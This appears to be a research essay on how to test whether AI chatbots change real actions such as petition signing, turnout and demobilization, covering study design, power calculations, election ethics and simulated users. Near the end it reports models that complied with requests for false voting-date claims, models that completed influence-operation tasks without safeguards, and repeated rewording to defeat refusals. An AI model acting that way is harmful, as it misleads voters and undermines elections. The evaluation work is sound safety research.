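Changed opinions can spread and affect many later decisions. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes a bandwagon effect, in which a false claim convinces more people because so many others seem to believe it. A count of signatures would miss that. And if a new opinion makes each of ten later acts 1 percentage point more likely, it produces as many extra acts as a request that makes one act 10 points more likely. But the opinion has to last until those ten occasions arise, and most of the change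 that researchers have measured fades sooner.

The acts in the experiments also required little of participants and were mostly benign. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this and don't know whether their results would extend to decisions such as getting vaccinated. Helping people support a charity they already like is very different from getting them to act against their own interests.

Exposure limits influence on both beliefs and actions. Tappin applies the argument of *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* to behavior as well as attitudes. In 2025, Chen and colleagues doubted that chatbots posed a substantial threat to democracy, largely because it is hard to get people to talk to them.

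These arguments are a good reason to measure actions alongside opinions, but they don't show that threat models should give actions more weight. That depends on how much AI adds to the effect of a plain request, which the petition experiments didn't measure.

### A real, checkable and harmless action

A good test needs an action that people really take, that researchers can verify and that does no harm. Signing a petition meets these conditions fairly well. The American Political Science Association's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, adopted in 2020, treats an invitation to sign as probably minimal risk in democracies that protect political rights. Under an authoritarian government, signers could face reprisals. Collecting opinions anonymously may remove that risk but makes it harder to check that a real person signed.

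In the petition experiments, the researchers sensibly counted completed forms without storing the names and email addresses sent to the petition website, which avoided creating a list of who supported what.

The petitions are part of politics, so researchers should also consider how many signatures their test adds. In the second study, a rise of 19.7 percentage points among roughly 8,000 people is about 1,600 extra signatures, or 200 per petition. That is unlikely to change a government's policy, but a much larger test might need to spread its signatures over more petitions.

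Chatbots sometimes persuade people with false claims, so researchers could correct those claims afterwards and offer to withdraw participants' signatures. Akbulut and colleagues made participants watch a video about the study and pass a quiz on it before they left, which is a better safeguard than text that people can skip.

### Four groups instead of two

To isolate AI uplift, a test needs two groups that the petition experiments lacked, one that gets a written request and one that talks to a person. The signing rates below are invented.

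| Group | What people get before they see the form | Share who sign |
|---|---|---|
| No request | A chat about an unrelated subject | 10% |
| Static request | The charity's best written appeal | 16% |
| Human request | A text chat with a trained fundraiser | 20% |
| AI conversation | A text chat with the model | 24% |

A study with only the first and last groups would show that AI raised signing by 14 points. The written appeal alone raised it by 6 points and the fundraiser by 10, so the AI's lead over the fundraiser is only 4 points.

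Uplift also depends on cost. A written appeal costs almost nothing to send, so the best alternative for a fixed budget may be a million appeals rather than a few thousand human conversations. Researchers should report the cost of each method as well as its effect. They should also let the fundraisers paste prepared answers, which the contests with canvassers didn't allow.

Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided how much to contribute to a group. Some got no message, some read a short fixed one, and some talked with an AI for at least 30 seconds. The AI adapted its arguments to each player, but to save money, the experiment used only one kind of appeal in the fixed messages. Such a comparison can overstate the AI's advantage if a stronger written message was available. The donation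 contest between Claude and professional canvassers had a human group but no written appeal.

To learn whether AI helps more with opinions or with actions, researchers would also have to vary the goal. They could randomly assign half the fundraisers and half the AI models to win support for the cause and the rest to get a signature, then measure both outcomes for everyone. This would avoid the problem in the petition experiments and Google DeepMind's tests, where the AI had one goal but the researchers compared its effects on two outcomes.

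Everyone assigned to a group should stay in the analysis, including people who leave during the conversation. In the petition experiments, 3% to 4% of people dropped out after assignment, and the researchers excluded them. Excluding them hardly matters when the effect is 20 points, but it could matter a lot when AI leads a human by 2 points, especially if more people leave conversations with one than with the other.

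### How many people a test needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if it exists. This is called 80% power. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If *p*₁ is the share who act in one group and *p*₂ the share in another, the number of people each group needs is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

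The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, which are the cutoffs on a bell curve for 5% significance and 80% power. To detect a rise from 10% to 12%, the calculation is

7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,800

| Change to detect | People per group | People in four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% | 60 | 240 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 | 2,700 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 15,300 |
| 50% to 51% | 39,000 | 157,000 |
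| 50% to 50.5% | 157,000 | 627,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many people. A small study is enough to show that a chatbot works better than no request, but not that it works better than a good fundraiser. If each group has 1,000 people, as in the second petition study, and about half of them sign, a test can reliably detect only differences of 6 percentage points or more.

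A test that compares the AI with each of the other three groups has three chances of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by three, which raises the requirement from 3,800 people per group to about 5,100.

The human group would be the most expensive. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, so 3,800 ten-minute conversations would cost about £90,000. A large developer can afford that, and it could reuse the human results for several models if it recruited participants the same way each time and ran a smaller human group with each new test to check that nothing had changed.

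### Why turnout is out of reach

Detecting a 1-point change in turnout would take 39,000 people per group, and 39,000 human conversations would cost more than £900,000. The four groups together would need more people than Prolific has active US users. The weeks before a model's release are too short for a developer to run a study this large and wait for an election and then for the official voting records.

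A turnout test of that size could also change who wins. In *Making a Difference*, Slough (2024) proposes that researchers calculate the largest effect their experiment could have on a race, compare it with the expected result, and not run the experiment if it could change the winner. In a simplified version of the calculation, three groups of about 39,000 get a message, for a total of about 118,000 people, or 2.4% of the electorate in a state with 5 million voters. If all of them switched sides, the margin would move by almost 5 points, so the researchers should avoid any race that might be closer than that.

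This assumption is extreme, since no message converts everyone, but it is safe. However, it leaves only lopsided races, where a message may work differently. Slough found that only two of 129 registered election experiments had discussed the risk of changing the outcome. *Protecting the Community* uses the controversy over an experiment with election flyers in Montana to argue that ordinary ethics boards don't solve this problem, because they mostly look at harm to individual participants.

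Outside release testing, universities and campaigns can still study how AI affects turnout. If a campaign already plans to text voters with a chatbot, researchers can randomize which voters it texts. Slough warns that the researchers remain responsible for how randomizing changes who gets the messages.

### Supporters, follow-up and exposure

Because the petition chatbots seemed to work mainly on people who already agreed, researchers should measure support before the conversation and report the results for supporters separately. But if half the participants are supporters, showing that AI's effect is 2 points larger on them than on everyone else takes around 15,000 people per group, about four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 2 points.

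The mix of participants also affects the average result. Velez and colleagues recruited from voter lists in California, Florida and South Dakota, where 39% of registered voters were Democrats and 31% were Republicans, but the people they randomized were 52% Democrats and 16% Republicans. In a sample like that, supporters of a petition popular with Democrats would be heavily overrepresented, so the average effect of a chatbot that mobilizes supporters would be higher than among voters as a whole. Reporting results for supporters and others separately lets readers adjust the average to a different population.

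A signature doesn't fade as a change of opinion can, so researchers would follow up for other reasons. They could ask whether people regret signing, whether they would sign again and whether their opinions changed. Many people won't answer. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, 3,412 of 5,198 people completed the survey five weeks later. At that rate, a test would have to start with about 5,800 people per group to keep 3,800. Records avoid this problem because they don't depend on replies. For example, a charity could report how many signers from each group had unsubscribed from its emails, without naming them.

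Finally, researchers have to multiply the results by a plausible level of exposure. Suppose a campaign sends 100,000 people the written appeal from the invented example, and 20% of them read it. The appeal raises signing by 6 points among readers, so it brings in 1,200 signatures. If 1% of the people contacted then talk with the chatbot, and this adds another 8 points, the chatbot brings in 80 more. If 10% talk with it, it brings in 800. A report that gave only the laboratory result would not distinguish these two cases.

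The people who reply to a campaign also differ from paid participants. They may be keener supporters who would have signed anyway, or people who want to argue. Developers can't know before release what share of people will reply, so they should publish results for several reply rates, including some as low as the 0.9% in Wisconsin.

### Cheaper substitutes for real actions

A test with real actions is slow and expensive, so developers will be tempted to use the easiest alternative, which is to ask people how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues criticize OpenAI for rating its o1 model a "medium risk" for persuasion mainly on this basis. They cite earlier research in which messages that people judged persuasive were rarely the ones that changed attitudes or behavior.

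Asking people what they intend to do is much better. O'Keefe found that intentions are an especially good guide to behavior and recommends measuring them when testing messages, because measuring behavior is often impractical. The petition experiments don't contradict this, because they compared signatures with support for the petition, not with an intention to sign it.

O'Keefe's finding is about which message works better, not how many people will act. People often say yes and don't follow through, so intentions can't replace actions in an estimate of harm. The finding also comes from comparing versions of a message, and it may not hold when comparing a person with a machine. People might make more promises to a human fundraiser out of politeness and then keep fewer of them. A developer could check this by measuring both intentions and actions in one large test. If the methods ranked in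 the same order on both, smaller tests of later models could rely on intentions.

Developers can also replace the participants with language models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) describes how much these automated tests differ. In some, another model judges a message. Others use a simulated person's stated beliefs, or apply a rule, such as whether the simulated person made a payment. No one spends real money under a payment rule, so it doesn't measure actual behavior.

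In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Liang Chen (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. The data came from 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. For a sample of 374 conversations, Chen gave a language model the real conversation up to a certain point and asked it to write the customer's next reply. Another model then classified the real and simulated replies.

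| Replies from people who never paid | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering a purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| About to buy | 4.3% | 4.3% |

Where a real parent wrote "Busy," the simulated one asked how much the service cost. The simulation made sales pressure look more effective than it was. After a pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 45% of real ones. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient didn't fix the problem, because the simulated versions of people who had paid then resisted too much.

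Chen's description of the simulation as nearly exact for buyers holds for their average position on a five-step scale, but the share who seemed to be considering a purchase still rose from 34% to 47%. Among people who never paid, the simulation correctly reproduced the share who were about to buy, so a test that counts only completed purchases might be less misleading than one that counts interest. This study can't confirm that, because it simulated one reply at a time, and small errors could build up over a whole conversation.

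Results can also depend on minor details of the simulation. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested an AI agent with simulated users who were told to say "please" and "thank you" less often. The agent's overall success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%, but 11 of 18 tasks moved into a different difficulty category. So a developer shouldn't rely on simulated users to measure a lead of a few percentage points.

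*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that nearly all the models it covers persuaded a simulated voter more than half the time. The voter was always o4-mini, so the result describes how easily that model agrees. Half may also be a low bar, because the persuader argued for a randomly chosen side. A voter who never changed position would already be on that side about half the time, unless the scoring excluded those cases.

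Simulated users are still useful for finding conversations in which a model lies or applies pressure, since no real person gets hurt. They can help a developer choose which versions of a model to test on people, but they can't show how many people would act.

### Testing for things people don't do

Demobilization needs a separate test because it aims to keep people from acting, and most importantly from voting. APSA's guidance warns researchers against putting false information into political processes or intervening on a scale that could change an election. A developer can't tell real voters the wrong polling day to measure how many don't vote as a result.

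As a harmless substitute, researchers could invite people to return the next day for a short paid task, then have a chatbot, a person or a written message discourage some of them from coming back. They could do the same with a sign-up that has a deadline. Afterwards they would explain the experiment and pay everyone, including those who stayed away. If 80% of people normally return, detecting a drop to 78% would take about 6,500 people per group.

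This test would count people who don't come back as part of the result, whereas most studies treat them as missing data. Researchers would need a record of who returned that doesn't depend on a survey, and they would have to make sure technical problems didn't keep more people away in one group than in another.

This test could show whether a conversation with AI is better than a written message at discouraging people from doing a task, but not how many votes the same conversation would prevent. People vote out of habit, duty and loyalty, and few have those reasons to do a five-minute task. They might be easier to discourage from the task than from voting because they care less about it, or harder because they are paid to do it.

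Refusal tests measure whether a model will help someone suppress votes. Williams and colleagues gave 13 models 2,200 harmful requests, including some for false claims that the voting date had changed in a particular area. Most of the models generally complied, and the few that refused also turned down harmless requests about elections. Those models are now old, but the study shows why a test needs harmless requests as well, since a model that refuses to discuss elections at all would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

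Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). These are good results, but even with no failures in 300 harmful requests, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. At that rate, someone who kept rewording a request would have an even chance of success within about 70 tries, if the tries were independent. One success would be enough, because they could send the same false notice to a million people.

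They could also write the notice themselves. Refusal matters more for work that is hard to do without AI, such as answering thousands of voters' replies or running a whole campaign. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and carry out influence operations on their own. With safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half, though Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction. These results don't show whether anyone who received the messages would stay home.

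A model can also keep people from voting by mistakenly giving them a wrong answer. Anthropic found that its models searched the web 92% to 95% of the time when people asked about the American midterms, but a search doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A better test would ask models for polling places and deadlines in hundreds of districts and compare the answers with official records. This would be cheap and wouldn't require any participants.

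After release, companies can monitor for real attempts. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans using the company's products for demobilization and says the company acts against attempts to "discourage participation." Monitoring can reveal tactics that no one thought to test and how often people try them. It can't show how many votes were lost, because investigators would need to know who received the messages and whether they voted. They would also face the same selection problem that Kim and colleagues faced with the 2016 suppression ads.
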